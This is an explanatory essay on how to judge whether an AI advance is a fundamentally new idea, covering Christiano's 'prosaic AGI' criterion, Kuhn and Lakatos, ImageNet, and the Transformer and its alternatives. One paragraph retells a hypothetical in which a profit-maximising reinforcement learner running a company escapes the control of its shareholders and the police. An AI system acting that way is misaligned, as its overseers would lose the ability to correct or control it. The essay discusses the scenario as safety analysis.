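# How to judge whether an advance in AI is a fundamental new insight

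## The "no new insights" criterion

The no-new-insights criterion comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's November 2016 definition of "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is, roughly, a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Christiano calls an AGI prosaic if it can be built with larger and better-tuned versions of existing methods, without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Forecasters, people who argue that AGI is far off, and researchers who plan how to make it safe now rely on this criterion. Christiano gave no test for whether an advance counts as a new idea.

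### The methods in question

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* starts with a much smaller case, fitting a straight line to a set of points. The line has two parameters, and each pair of values gives a candidate model that predicts y from x. The model's error is measured by the square of the gap between the prediction and the true value. One can compute the best values for a line directly, but not for a modern network with billions of parameters, so engineers use gradient descent. They work out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, make the change, and repeat. Deep learning is this kind of search over large neural networks.

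A language model is a network that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, engineers feed it an enormous quantity of writing and adjust the parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t).

Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the answers.

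Most language models use the Transformer, an architecture (a fixed pattern of computation) that Google researchers introduced in June 2017, seven months after Christiano's post. Its central operation is attention, which computes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens for each token. The weights depend on what those other tokens contain. During training, the network can do this for every position in a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

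In reinforcement learning, the network takes an action, such as making a move in a game or writing an answer, and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Someone has to decide what earns the reward, but the network doesn't need to be shown the right action. Chatbot developers usually pretrain a model on text before applying reinforcement learning.

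That choice of reward is one source of the alignment problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano defined alignment as an AI system trying to do what its users want. By this definition, an aligned system can still make mistakes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the problem slightly differently, in terms of behavior, as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Its approach is to have the agent learn the reward function from feedback instead of having a programmer write it.

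### Christiano's post of November 2016

Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, was arguing about research priorities in the post. A common view at the time was that nobody could do useful work on alignment before knowing what powerful AI would look like. He replied that people might already know. He wrote that the first AGI could conceivably be one that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" and turns up no "unknown unknowns", in which case researchers could start work on alignment straight away.

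He named two sets of ingredients that might suffice:

- On the side of architecture, a large neural network might reproduce "fast" human cognition, the kind that takes a person a moment and no deliberation. Engineers could couple it to simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory, and the whole might amount to a computational architecture of human level.
- On the side of training, some variant of reinforcement learning might get that architecture to carry out human-level cognition. He expected a mixture of ideas already in circulation: model-based reinforcement learning (the agent learns to predict its environment and plans with the predictions), imitation learning (it copies people) and hierarchical reinforcement learning (it breaks long tasks into shorter ones).

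In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described the recipe more abstractly. One defines an objective and a very broad class of models with attention and internal workspaces, then searches that class for a model that scores well. These are the same parts as in the straight-line example, on a vastly larger scale.

Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought that over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He guessed that a forecaster in 1990 could already have given the same cluster of methods a substantial share of the probability. The 10% figure is a modest lower bound, but it was enough for his argument. If prosaic AGI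 was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level systems within 10 to 20 years (by 2026 to 2036). He also guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later.

The danger he had in mind came from reinforcement learning. He imagined an autonomous company run by a reinforcement learner instead of human managers, with the goal of maximizing profit. Profit is easy to compute, so one can train for it. The shareholders benefit as long as they control the hardware and the reward signal. They may lose that control once such companies are much more powerful than their owners and the police. Nobody had a ready way to train the system to represent the shareholders' actual interests rather than profit.

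Christiano allowed that people would learn a good deal from building a prosaic AGI. They would learn that no new ideas were necessary, which he called surprising in itself. They would also find out which of the known approaches works, fill in many details of design and training, and get experimental data. He thought that having the system to work with might make alignment researchers several times more efficient without giving them the understanding they lacked. So the claim that an advance "taught us a lot" does not show that it fails the criterion.

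### Where the wording is loose

The post has several descriptions of the same condition, and they do not pick out the same advances.

An idea about how intelligence works is a piece of understanding, while an unknown unknown is something nobody thought to ask about. In 2016, AI researchers already knew that machines needed far more examples than people do to learn a new task. A method that closed this gap might rest on a deep new idea, but it would answer a question people had been asking for years. Engineers can also run an old method on a larger scale and get behaviour that no one predicted. They have then met an unknown unknown without anybody having had a new idea.

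Christiano listed model architectures, optimisation strategies, tricks for reducing variance and auxiliary objectives (extra things to train for, beside the main one) as details that researchers would settle on the way to prosaic AGI, and he held that existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on most of them. A network designer may well call a new architecture the most important idea of the decade, and Christiano partly conceded this when he wrote that large-scale architectural decisions were the details most likely to prove critical. He also did not treat every change of method as a detail. He expected a superhuman prosaic system to come from reinforcement learning because, in his view, "extending other frameworks to superhuman performance would require new ideas".

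The most usable version of the criterion in Christiano's post is a passing remark. He wrote that prosaic AGI had reached the point where one could write down some code and say that maybe it would work, with enough computing power and a lot of fiddling with the knobs. This suggests a fairly concrete test, which is to pick a date and ask whether a competent programmer could have written the program then. But if the wording is read so broadly that "fiddling with the knobs" includes inventing the Transformer, hardly any advance will count as a new insight.

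"Enough computing power" is the more serious problem. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that existing techniques would produce general intelligence if given enough of it, and he argued from evolution. Evolution produced people by trying random genomes, keeping those that made the fittest organisms, varying them a little and trying again. A search over neural networks works in much the same way, so with enough computation it should produce intelligence too. A naive comparison puts the requirement at about 10^20 times the computation used in the experiments of 2018. A critic can object that evolution may almost never produce intelligence, and that people can ask the question only because they live on a planet where it did. Christiano answered that octopuses are fairly clever and that their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm, so considerable intelligence evolved at least twice on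 Earth.

If the argument is right, AGI needs no new insight given unlimited computation, so the criterion excludes nothing unless it specifies a limit on computation. Christiano framed the question similarly in 2018, asking which aspects of human cognition take so much computation to find by brute-force search that people have to understand them first. His candidates were traits whose benefits appear over long timescales, such as curiosity, because evaluating each proposed version might take whole lifetimes.

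Christiano's criterion also changed in a later interview. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him how much the architecture could change before the result stopped being prosaic AI, and he answered from the standpoint of alignment research. He imagined AI researchers handing over a black box that produces outputs from inputs and adjusts to score better when somebody scores those outputs. An alignment researcher might care about the form of the objective but can ignore most of what is inside the box. People in machine learning might find a future system quite different from their 2018 work, but it would still count as prosaic as long as the change left "the nature of the game" alone from the perspective of alignment. This rule is reasonable for his purposes, but unlike the one in the post, it concerns the uses of a method rather than the ideas behind it.

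By August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the phrase had become "an extrapolation of existing techniques", and the interviewers' summary describes prosaic AI as AI that looks like current systems. It is easier to judge whether a system resembles current ones than whether it is novel, but only if "current" refers to a fixed date. The Transformer did not exist in November 2016 but did by August 2019. Someone who updates the comparison every year can find each step unremarkable, however large the total change.

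Two examples show how far these readings can differ. Before neural networks worked well, many researchers favoured expert systems, which combine facts using explicit rules. The move from them to deep learning was about as large a change in ideas about machine intelligence as the field has had. Yet Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he would not much regret alignment work on expert systems, since many of the philosophical difficulties are basically the same, though he also said that he did not know the history well. The second example is a future system, the "brain-like AGI" described in the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, which would use algorithmic tricks found in human brains but not yet in any machine. It would still be machine learning, because scaled-up learning algorithms would be central to it, and on a generous reading it would fit Christiano's black box. According to the essay, however,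 differences within machine learning matter hugely for alignment.

### Who needs a verdict

The right answer to Wiblin's question depends on why someone is asking it. At least three kinds of people need to know whether an advance was a fundamental new insight.

Forecasters usually estimate when AGI will arrive by extending a trend. In 2021 Christiano told Filan that he saw a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI could do most of what people do, and much faster, with perhaps a 25% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. He expected change to be quick once AI was doing much of the world's work, partly because the cost of getting the same result from an AI system had been halving in something like a year. Part of that decline came from better software, which took new ideas. A forecast based on the trend can therefore allow for any number of new ideas, provided they keep arriving at about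 the usual rate. The forecast would be wrong if an advance changed the slope of the trend, or if the trend stopped because a necessary advance didn't come.

Some sceptics argue that AGI is far off because a breakthrough is missing. In 2018 Christiano illustrated this dispute by suggesting that existing systems were plausibly about as sophisticated as insects. Some people would conclude that the field had come a substantial part of the way to human intelligence, while others would say that insects show almost none of the interesting properties of reasoning. More computation does not settle the dispute, because the two camps disagree about what is missing. Sceptics have to say what is missing in advance. Otherwise, when a machine does what they thought impossible, one side can say that the breakthrough has happened and the other that it was never needed.

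Alignment researchers want to know whether their current work will apply to future systems. *Foom & Doom 2* gives one reason to worry that it won't, while the 2023 essay *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* takes the opposite view. It observes that most of the unconventional methods people have tried, such as optimisation algorithms modelled on biological neurons, do not work very well, and that the advances that do work typically fit in with current alignment methods. But that record only runs to 2023, and a record of small changes may be a poor guide to a large one. Even a fundamental new insight would not necessarily mean starting again, so researchers need to know which assumption the new method breaks. Christiano thought work on prosaic AGI was worthwhile even for someone certain that at least one qualitative change was coming, because gradient descent over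 rich classes of models would probably remain one technique among several.

Different purposes may need different tests. One test is whether the architecture or the training objective changed, or whether the advance rests on a new principle rather than a new combination of known parts. Another, which matters most to forecasters, is whether error now falls faster as computation grows. A third is whether the result would have surprised researchers at some earlier date, and a fourth is whether it breaks an assumption on which an alignment method depends. These tests all compare the advance with something older, so each needs as a baseline a dated statement of the methods that already existed.

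## Stating what the current paradigm is

Anyone who calls an advance new has to say what it is being compared with. People in AI often answer "the current paradigm" without saying what belongs to it. The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, who used it to explain how whole fields change course. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who disagreed with him, separated the ideas that researchers refuse to give up from those they are willing to revise. His distinction fits the no-new-insights criterion more closely.

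### Kuhn's paradigms

Kuhn used "paradigm" in a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a piece of work that a community accepts as a model of how to do its science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions and Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry among Kuhn's examples. An exemplar gives researchers new puzzles, methods for solving them and a standard for judging the answers. In the wide sense, which Kuhn later called the disciplinary matrix, a paradigm is everything the community shares, including theories, values, instruments and techniques.

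Most research is what Kuhn called normal science. Scientists hold the framework fixed and solve puzzles within it, expecting each puzzle to have an answer of a familiar kind. A result that doesn't fit is an anomaly, and they ignore it or explain it away if they can. They may lose confidence in the framework when serious anomalies accumulate, or when one undermines everyday work, for instance by casting doubt on an instrument that everybody uses. If confidence fails widely, the field is in crisis, and a revolution may follow in which a new framework, or disciplinary matrix, replaces the old one. The new framework has to solve most of the puzzles that caused the crisis and still solve most of the problems the old one could. Some of the old explanations may be lost, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss.

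Kuhn's most disputed claim was that different paradigms are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, though he did not mean that they cannot be compared. One reason is that standards of judgment change. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's gravity a poor explanation because it acted at a distance without any mechanism. After Newton's theory had become the model, physicists no longer objected that Coulomb's law of electrical attraction lacked a mechanism, and they counted its resemblance to Newton's equation in its favour. Kuhn also argued that people trained in different paradigms observe different things, and that key words change meaning ("mass" does not mean quite the same thing in Newton's theory as in Einstein's).

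Kuhn's idea of a paradigm is difficult to use in judging an advance in AI, for two reasons. First, Kuhn thought that scientists judge new work by its similarity to an exemplar, and that no set of rules can replace that judgment. If he was right, a written definition will never quite capture a paradigm. Second, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was describing physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology, and he believed that the social sciences and the humanities develop in a different pattern. Machine learning is largely engineering, so it may not follow the pattern he described either.

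### Lakatos's hard core and protective belt

Lakatos used the term "research programme" for a series of theories that share a hard core, the commitments that researchers do not give up when they run into trouble. His main example in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) was Newton's physics. Its hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The hard core is surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends light and how many planets there are.

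The belt is necessary because the four laws alone don't tell an astronomer what she will see in the sky. She also has to assume positions, masses and velocities. If the core and the belt together predict an observation that does not occur, something in the combination is false, but logic does not show which part. Newtonians usually blamed the belt. If a planet strayed from its computed path, they checked their assumptions about refraction or looked for an unknown planet pulling on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes the core as protected "by methodological fiat", meaning that scientists decide to protect it and are not forced to by the evidence. Astronomers put up with a known error in the predicted orbit of Mercury for decades, until Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, and Lakatos thought they were right to wait.

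Lakatos used predictions to tell sensible persistence from stubbornness. In a progressive programme, each revision leads to a prediction that no one would expect from rival programmes or common opinion, and some of these predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley observed a short stretch of a comet's path, used Newton's theory to calculate that it would return in 72 years, and was right. In a degenerating programme, the revisions only accommodate known facts. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction with an assumption made up afterwards. He set no deadline for abandoning a programme, since a young one may need decades to produce anything and a degenerating one may recover.

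In these terms, AGI is prosaic in Christiano's sense if researchers reach it by revising only the protective belt of the methods they already have. A fundamental new insight is then a change to the hard core. Whether the core has changed is a separate question from whether the programme is progressing. Newton's followers made striking predictions for two centuries with the same four laws, and a researcher could replace the core of a programme without making any progress. So an impressive result in AI does not by itself show that anyone had a fundamentally new idea.

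### Deep learning and the ImageNet contest

To apply Lakatos's scheme to machine learning, one has to find the field's equivalent of Newton's laws. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) proposed the "model-type", a family of models that extract patterns from data in a similar way. Neural networks and decision trees are model-types. So are support vector machines, which sort data into classes and often work well with few examples.

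Researchers commit to a model-type much as Kuhn's scientists commit to a paradigm, and the commitment affects which problems they choose. Deep learning did well on images and badly on causal and logical reasoning, so its supporters worked on making neural networks reason. The commitment affects which solutions they try too, because they adjust the favoured model before they consider a different one. They also build what the model-type needs, which for deep learning meant large datasets, graphics chips and software that computes gradients automatically. If the method still fails, they can blame a shortage of data or computing power, just as a Newtonian could blame an unseen planet.

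But Dotan and Milli point out that model-types "are not theories". A neural network is a tool that works well or badly, so it can't be true or false in the way Newton's law of gravitation can. The nearest thing to a hard core in their account is committed researchers' belief that success on some problems is a sign their model-type will, with more work, succeed on many others. This belief can be wrong, so anyone stating a hard core for machine learning should probably make a claim about what a method can do, not just name the method.

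Their main example is ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep learning models.

Dotan and Milli object to the explanation that deep learning prevailed because it was the better method, since it had already been winning contests without much effect on the field. A Swiss team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had won four computer vision competitions with it between May 2011 and September 2012. ImageNet differed from other contests largely in its size. In 2010 it had 1,461,406 images, about 74 times as many as the established contest, PASCAL VOC, which had 19,737 images in 20 classes. Some researchers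 had doubted that so large a collection was worth building. After 2012 many came to believe that they could make progress simply with bigger datasets and more computation. AlexNet's designers encouraged this belief by writing that faster chips and more data would improve their results. OpenAI estimated that the computation used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterward.

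The standards of comparison therefore changed along with the method. Dotan and Milli illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, one that does better with little data and one that does better with a lot. Which model is better depends on how much data is available. Researchers who took ImageNet as the decisive test chose the conditions in which deep learning does best. A hospital with a few hundred patient records, or a regulator who wants to know why a program refused a loan, might have chosen another test.

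There is little sign here of the crisis that Kuhn describes. According to the three researchers who later shared a Turing Award for deep learning, the mainstream had largely abandoned neural networks for image recognition before 2012, which suggests that it was fairly content with the alternatives. One sceptic asked the ImageNet team why they wanted thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one object well, which sounds like ordinary impatience with an unsolved puzzle. The earlier collapse of expert systems looks more like a crisis. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes projects in which specialists and programmers spent years or even decades writing rules by hand, and the systems broke down as they grew and made errors of common sense.

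The case for incommensurability is better, but only in a weak form. Dotan and Milli claim only that the two camps disagreed over methods of evaluation, and they see no need to suppose that the camps spoke different languages or lived in different worlds. Even this may overstate the difficulty, since someone who preferred support vector machines could read the figures of 25.8% and 16.4% as easily as anyone else. Both sides could also plot the two imaginary models on one graph, agree on every point, and disagree only over which part of the graph mattered. There was also some Kuhn-loss, because older methods often did better on small datasets and were easier to interpret.

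The move to deep learning consisted mostly of better results and a change in which results people cared about. It reorganised the field within about two years, but neural networks were decades old by then. Many people consider ReLU, a new formula for the step between layers, essential to their revival. Dotan and Milli class it as a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses and the network does not learn. People may reasonably call such an upheaval a paradigm shift, but it is poor evidence of a new idea about intelligence.

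Lakatos's test of progress fits the case fairly well. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, made a forecast that contradicted what sceptics of large datasets expected, and error rates in the ImageNet contest kept falling. But entrants were also redesigning their networks during this period, so the falling error rates don't cleanly confirm the forecast.

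### Three candidate hard cores

Dhar counts four paradigms in AI: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and, most recently, "general intelligence", by which he means large pretrained models such as GPT-3. He calls the last a fundamental departure because engineers used to build each system for one job. A model trained to predict pneumonia at one hospital might not work at the hospital down the road, whereas people can use a pretrained model for many tasks that its makers never trained it for.

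This division of the history is reasonable, but it depends on describing systems by their uses and by the source of their knowledge. If we instead describe them by how engineers build them, the fourth paradigm is a variety of the third, because Dhar's exemplar for the third is the deep neural network and his exemplar for the fourth is the pretrained deep neural network.

Writers also draw the line between core and belt in different places. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of systems that predict their environments, puts a model's architecture and built-in assumptions in the hard core and its learned parameters in the belt. Dotan and Milli treat the number of layers and the operations between them as adjustments that researchers make while staying committed to deep learning. Changing the formula between layers would therefore change the core in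 the first account but only the belt in the second. The accounts are compatible because Chu and colleagues describe a single model that has to revise itself, while Dotan and Milli describe a research community. But someone who uses the term "hard core" without saying which of these it applies to can classify the same change either way.

For the language models of recent years, there are at least three plausible ways to state the hard core:

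- **Core A:** neural networks trained by gradient descent. Christiano could have written this in November 2016.
- **Core B:** Transformers trained to predict the next token. This was a natural description of leading language models at the end of 2020.
- **Core C:** pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning. By the end of 2022 this described the best-known chatbots.

The same advance can count as a refinement, a break with the past or routine work, depending on which core is used. Suppose a developer trains a pretrained Transformer further on its own attempts at mathematics problems, giving a reward whenever an automatic check finds the answer correct. Under Core A this is a revision of the belt, because the system is still a neural network and gradient descent still adjusts it. Under Core B it breaks the core, because the model no longer learns only by predicting the next token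 of existing text. Under Core C it is routine work, because the developer has done what the core describes and changed only the source of the reward.

Other advances divide the three cores differently. The table applies each core exactly as worded above.

| Advance | Core A | Core B | Core C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, after pretraining | kept | broken | kept |
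| Reinforcement learning from scratch, with no pretraining on text | kept | broken | broken |
| The usual chatbot recipe, with a search method that uses no gradients in place of gradient descent | broken | broken | kept |

The last row shows that a core that sounds broad does not always allow the most changes. Core A covers almost any network anyone might design, but it requires gradient descent, so replacing gradient descent contradicts it. Core C still holds because it does not specify how the parameters change. Small changes in wording can also affect what a core allows. If Core C specified reinforcement learning from human ratings, using automatically checked answers instead would contradict it.

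Which of the three to treat as the hard core of AI depends on the claim under examination. None is the true one, because researchers don't all share one set of commitments. Somebody can believe firmly in neural networks, for example, while expecting Transformers to disappear. A 2020 argument that predicting text would never produce sound mathematical reasoning was about Core B, so a success that relied on reinforcement learning does not refute it. The same success does count against an argument that neural networks of any kind would fail, which is about Core A.

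The date of the baseline should come from the claim as well. A fair test of Christiano's prediction needs a baseline from November 2016, because one from 2019 would already include the Transformer and so couldn't be used to judge whether it was a fundamental idea. Core A is much less sensitive to the date, because its wording described a great deal of AI research in 2016 and still does. But because it fits ten years of very different systems, it does little to distinguish between them.

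### Baselines that move after the event

If nobody has fixed the baseline, people tend to choose one after they have seen the result. Lakatos had studied this in mathematics before he wrote about physics. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, follows a class of imaginary students through a conjecture of Euler's about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. It holds that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always two:

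V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula holds. A student then proposes a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4 instead of 2. One way to save the conjecture is to say the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron, a move Lakatos called monster-barring.

Someone who keeps doing this ends up saying only that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a hasty exclusion can also rule out solids that satisfy the formula. Barring every solid with a hole, for example, excludes a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it and ring-shaped faces at the two ends, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces and so satisfies the formula.

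Critics of an AI method engage in monster-barring when they say the method will never do some task and then, once a system does it, say the system isn't really an example of the method. They may object that the system has a new training stage, uses a calculator, or tries many answers and picks one. Some of these objections are correct. The argument over whether reasoning models are "just LLMs" (large language models) is partly of this kind. Settling it requires knowing both how the models are designed and what each side meant by a language model before the result came in.

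Defenders of a method make the opposite mistake by stretching the concept until it covers everything. Suppose someone predicts that AI will need no new ideas, and it later turns out to need pretraining on huge amounts of text. Christiano's 2016 list of ingredients included imitation learning, and one can describe learning to predict human writing as imitation, so a defender can say that pretraining was on the list all along. But a programmer who read "imitation learning" in 2016 would not have known from it to build a large language model. If a general phrase counts as anticipating every later method that fits it, the prediction cannot fail.

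Defenders can also say that a method failed only because the computer was too small. They have sometimes been right, but they can always make this excuse unless the baseline sets a limit on computation, which Christiano's criterion does not.

Changing a definition can be an improvement rather than an evasion. In Lakatos's dialogue, counterexamples lead the students to better concepts of a polyhedron. A researcher may likewise learn from an unexpected result that "language model" was a poor category. The honest course is to judge the old claim by the old definition and use the new one for the next claim.

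### Writing the core down in advance

The remedy is to write down the hard core before the result is known. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar demand. He held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters will say in advance what observation would refute it. Lakatos thought this unrealistic, because scientists do not drop a good theory over one bad result. He suspected that some Newtonians could not have answered if Popper had asked what would make them give up Newton's theory.

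To write a baseline, people only have to state which changes would leave them with the same method and which would give them a different one. A sceptic and an enthusiast can agree on that while disagreeing completely about whether the method will work. This is a weaker requirement than Popper's, because nobody has to promise to abandon neural networks if a prediction fails. Lakatos allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they "keep the record public", and a dated baseline is such a record.

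A baseline for a claim made at the end of 2020 might read as follows:

As of 31 December 2020, the core of the paradigm was that a Transformer, trained by gradient descent to predict the next token of existing text, can learn to do the task. Its belt was the number of parameters and layers, the choice and amount of text, and the numerical settings of training. Any other training objective, or any replacement for attention, was outside the core. The model case was GPT-3, as OpenAI described it in 2020, and the paradigm covered computation up to 1,000 times the amount used to train it.

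The limit on computation is arbitrary, and another author might choose a larger one, but some limit is needed for the reason given above. The model case is included because Kuhn may be right that people recognise a paradigm partly by its resemblance to an exemplar. If so, a definition will leave borderline cases, which the two sides can compare with an actual system.

Some advances will raise questions that a baseline's author didn't anticipate. For example, the statement above has no rule on whether a model may use a calculator while it answers. The fair verdict on such a case is that it is undecided under that baseline. The author can add a rule about calculators for later claims, give the new version its own date, and keep the old version available to readers.

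## Checking for a new architecture or training objective

The most direct test of novelty is whether the architecture or the training objective has changed, since these are what people usually specify when they describe a baseline. An engineer with the code can often check this quickly. It is harder to decide which changes make a network a different kind of network, and two researchers have a bet that depends on the answer for the Transformer.

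### How self-attention works

Inside a Transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that the network updates from layer to layer. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices, which gives three more vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much each token affects another, and values carry the information that passes between them. For token t the calculation has three steps:

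1. Take the dot product of token t's query with the key of every token up to and including t (multiply matching entries and add the results). Divide by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. This gives one score per token.
2. Raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add everything up.

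As a formula, with both sums running over the tokens up to t:

o(t) = Σ w(t,i) v(i), where w(t,i) = exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d) / Σ exp(q(t)·k(j)/√d).

If three tokens score 2, 0 and 1, their weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value.

A Transformer computes attention several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called a head. A small feed-forward network then processes every token separately, so tokens influence one another only through attention. The dot products don't depend on word order, so designers add a positional encoding. A common kind, rotary position encoding, rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text.

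The drawback is the amount of computation. The model makes t comparisons for token t, so it makes n(n+1)/2 for a text of n tokens. That is about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many.

### What the alternatives replace

Linear attention replaces the exponential. Instead of exp(q·k), the designer uses φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some simple function applied to each vector separately. The query can then come outside the sum over earlier tokens, and the network no longer has to go back to those tokens one by one. It keeps two running totals:

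S(t) = S(t−1) + φ(k(t)) v(t)ᵀ and z(t) = z(t−1) + φ(k(t)).

The output is φ(q(t))ᵀS(t) divided by φ(q(t))ᵀz(t). If φ doesn't change the dimension d of the vectors, S holds d² numbers and z holds d, however long the text is. For a head with d = 128, the total is 16,512 numbers. An ordinary attention head of the same size stores a key and a value for every token, which is 256 numbers per token. It therefore stores more than 16,512 numbers after 65 tokens, and 25.6 million after 100,000.

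State-space models come from a different tradition, the mathematics of signals and control. They also keep a fixed-size state, h, and update it as each input x arrives:

h(t) = A h(t−1) + B x(t), y(t) = C h(t).

The matrix A sets how quickly old information fades, B determines what enters the state, and C determines what the layer reads out. S4, an influential model of this kind, uses the same matrices for every token, while in its successor Mamba, parts of them depend on the token.

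A fixed-size memory cannot hold everything in a long text. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) warns that purely linear models may lose some of full attention's ability to retrieve distant information. A user would notice this loss when asking for a telephone number from page 3 of a long file. Hybrid models compromise by keeping full attention in some layers and using a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest.

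Researchers describe the mix of linear-attention and full-attention layers in different ways. Most write 3:1 for three linear layers to each full-attention layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) divides the total number of layers by the number of full-attention layers, so the same design is 4:1 there. Giving the two layer counts is safer.

### Why the boundary blurs

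Before the Transformer, the leading language models were recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and update a hidden state at each token. The running totals in linear attention are also a hidden state that the network updates at each token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows in a lemma that one head of linear attention of dimension d can be viewed as a recurrent layer with a hidden state of d² + d numbers, the same total as above. So linear attention is both a variant of attention and a recurrent network.

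One can go in the other direction as well. Starting from an empty state and writing out the state-space update for all the tokens so far gives

y(t) = Σ C A^(t−i) B x(i).

This is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, as in attention. C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value, while the power of A reduces the weight of distant tokens. In S4 the weight depends only on the distance between two tokens. If B and C depend on the tokens, as in Mamba, the formula is close to linear attention with decay. *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* (2023), by Hazy Research, a Stanford group that develops such models, makes the same connection and says that certain linear-attention layers resemble simple state-space models.

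Full attention with the exponential is still different, because its store of keys and values grows with the text. A judge who needs a sharp line could draw it between a memory that grows and one that doesn't, but people who write questions about Transformers have rarely done so.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

By October 2022, Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, had a bet on whether the Transformer would last. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition, which is that a "Transformer-like model" will still be state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that this will happen, and Rush bet that it won't.

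Rush told the Stanford linguist Chris Potts that he made the bet because S4 was doing well on various tasks and he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still come up with something radically new (Potts, 2022, *Podcast episode*). In the same interview, he said he expected to lose. Large training runs take years of planning, so the people in charge of them avoid major changes. Chipmakers also design hardware for whatever works now, which makes a new architecture harder to try. Rush called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing.

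Frankle was more cheerful about the bet in Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, recorded in 2023. He said he couldn't wait to collect, and pointed out that convolutional and recurrent networks had also lasted for decades. His colleague Abhinav Venigalla replied that much of the bet "hinges on what counts as attention". Frankle then suggested, half joking, that a fully connected feed-forward network is just a Transformer with very simple attention, which would define attention so broadly that he could hardly lose.

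Forecasters have given very different odds. The forecasting site Metaculus put nearly the same proposition to its users in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). Their community estimate for the Transformer was 72% by October 2024, from 13 forecasters. It was later 90%, from 16 forecasters, and on 22 November 2025 it was 98%, from 19. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the odds were 56% in August 2025 and 64% on 19 April 2026. The wager stays open until 1 January 2027.

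Uncertainty over the terms may explain some of the gap between 98% and 64% for almost the same event, although 19 forecasters and a play-money price are weak evidence. One Manifold user complained that the wager's own page had no details. Another asked about hybrids and got an answer only from a fellow trader. A third reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Rush apparently answered that such a model is a Transformer if its experts are Transformers.

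A trader who had bet against the Transformer gave a different reason for selling. He now expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. If he is right, Frankle may win even if nobody has shown that the Transformer is hard to beat. Venigalla made the related point on Latent Space that popular models always run fast on existing hardware, because nobody would have developed them otherwise. So an architecture's survival is only weak evidence that no better one exists.

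### One hybrid under three wordings

Other question writers have tried to define their terms. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a long list of components for the Manifold question *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*. A "transformer-like" model must have multi-head self-attention or a close approximation, feed-forward networks that act on each position, and positional encoding. Barnett also permits changes such as approximations that avoid the quadratic scaling of self-attention, recurrent layers combined with self-attention, different activation functions, and external tools.

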